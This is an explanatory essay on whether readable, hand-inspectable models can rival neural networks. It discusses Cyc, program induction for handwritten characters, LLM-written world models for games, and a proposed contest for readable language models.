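Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984, is the largest attempt to write a readable model of everyday knowledge by hand. Its staff used formal logic to write facts and rules, such as that people are awake when they are working, and grouped them into contexts called microtheories. In one microtheory they could write that vampires do not exist, and in another, about the novel *Dracula*, that Dracula is a vampire. This grouping lets a reader or the program work on one subject at a time.

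Lenat estimated in 1986 that Cyc would take at least 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. According to *Cyc*, Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of the project, it had taken about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million after four decades. With around 1.5 million concepts, naming one takes about 21 bits. If a typical assertion links three concepts, all of them together take almost two billion bits.

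Cyc is large, but most of its assertions are easy to read individually. Companies and government agencies used it for particular tasks, such as helping hospital researchers search patient records. Lenat originally planned for it to extend itself by reading ordinary text, but it never became able to do so, and its range did not come close to a language model's. Reasoning over so many assertions was slow, so the developers added around a thousand specialised inference modules. Someone who wants to know what Cyc will conclude has to understand those modules as well as the assertions.

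Cyc's failure to match language models is only weak evidence that no readable model can. At the project's average rate of 15,000 assertions per person-year, writing down 120 million facts would take 8,000 person-years, and ten billion would take about 670,000, so its staff may have run out of time. They also wrote mostly definite statements, while much of the information in a language model is about how likely things are.

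### Programs that computers wrote

A computer can also search for a readable program, which saves most of the human labour. Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum did this for handwritten characters in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015). Their system represents a character as a small program that draws it. The program specifies the number of strokes, the simple movements that make up each stroke, and where each stroke starts relative to the others. Random variation in the movements accounts for differences in handwriting.

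The system learned from 30 alphabets what strokes are usually like, and could then infer a program for a new character from one example. When it had to find the same character among 20 from an unfamiliar alphabet, it was wrong 3.3% of the time, compared with 4.5% for people and 8% for the better of two neural networks. When it drew new examples, judges could tell its drawings from people's only about 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

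In this case a readable model was also the more accurate one, but the researchers had supplied its main concepts. Every program the system could write was made of strokes, so it did not have to discover that characters consist of them.

Newer systems use a language model to write the program. *WorldCoder* (2024), by Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis, describes an agent that explores simple grid puzzles, writes Python code to predict what each action will do, and rewrites the code when a prediction fails. The agent needed far fewer moves to learn a puzzle than standard methods that train a neural network by trial and error.

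Wasu Top Piriyakulkij and colleagues (2025) divided the work further in *PoE-World*. Their system has a language model write many short programs, each covering one regularity, such as what happens when a ball hits a paddle. It combines their predictions by multiplying them:

$$p(s' \mid s, a) \propto \prod_i p_i(s' \mid s, a)^{\theta_i}$$

Here $s$ is the current state of the game, $a$ is the player's action, $s'$ is the next state, and $\theta_i$ is a weight for how much to trust program $i$. The system learned models of the Atari games *Pong* and *Montezuma's Revenge* from short demonstrations. A reader can inspect or remove one program at a time, but the weights are fitted for all the programs together, so removing a program may change how well the others work.

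Wolfgang Lehrach and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a similar approach for board and card games in 2025. A language model turned written rules and examples of play into code, and a search program used that code to choose moves. In nine of ten games, the system matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro playing directly.

These systems show that a large, hard-to-read network can help find a small, readable model. The network does not count towards the finished model's size, because the model runs without it. But each of these worlds was already known to have a short description. The original cartridge of *Montezuma's Revenge* held only eight kilobytes, and a board game's rules fit in a leaflet. The Atari system also received a list of the objects on the screen and their positions, so it did not have to identify them from the pixels. No result of this kind exists for ordinary text or a living cell.

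### A readable model that nobody can find

People who disagree about readable models are often answering different questions. Some ask whether such a model exists, and others ask whether anybody could find it. A readable model can exist even if nobody could find it in practice. For example, the code and seed of a pseudorandom generator are a short, readable description of its output, but someone who sees only the output has no practical way to find the seed.

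This difference came up in the discussion of 1a3orn's essay. One commenter argued that anyone who believes in interpretability should also believe that a readable model exists, since interpretability means translating a network into one, and that it would make sense to look for that model directly. 1a3orn replied that such a model can exist even if translating a trained network is the only feasible way to find it. For example, many neural networks can be rewritten exactly as decision trees, which are branching series of yes-or-no questions, but a search among decision trees might not find the right one even in billions of years. A tree large enough to reproduce such a network would not be readable either.

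Neural networks are easier to find than programs because their weights can change gradually. Training calculates, for each of a billion weights, whether raising it slightly would reduce the error, so all the weights can be adjusted at once. Programs can rarely be improved this way, because changing one character usually breaks a program, and one that is nearly right may predict no better than one that is entirely wrong.

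Ruthenis accepts this account of why earlier attempts to learn symbolic models failed. Someone who starts with sparse, orderly diagrams and keeps changing them to make the search easier will end up with something close to a neural network. Ruthenis therefore proposes letting the search take any form and requiring only that its result be readable. A researcher who works on finding programs automatically objected that this would need a major breakthrough in that field, if not a complete solution to its central problem, and saw no specific method in the proposal for achieving one. Ruthenis kept some ideas private because they might also help people build dangerous AI, so outsiders can't assess them.

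The history of chess programs suggests that a readable model can be worth having even if a network eventually beats it. Programmers improved Stockfish's hand-written evaluation for more than a decade, and it was both strong and readable. One participant in the 2023 discussion thought such formulae would have kept improving if networks had not replaced them. This is possible, but nobody has continued the work long enough to find out how much they could improve.

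A contest could test whether an accurate model of language can be readable. Entries could be up to 16 MB, the limit in OpenAI's Parameter Golf, but would have to consist of readable source code and tables instead of weights. The organisers would measure how well each entry predicts new text. They would also ask outsiders to make specified changes to it, such as making penguins native to Canada, and to say in advance which predictions would change. An entry that came close to 1.12 bits per byte, and that outsiders could edit reliably, would prove that a readable model exists at that level of accuracy. If every entry failed, the most likely explanation would be that such a model exists but nobody had found it.
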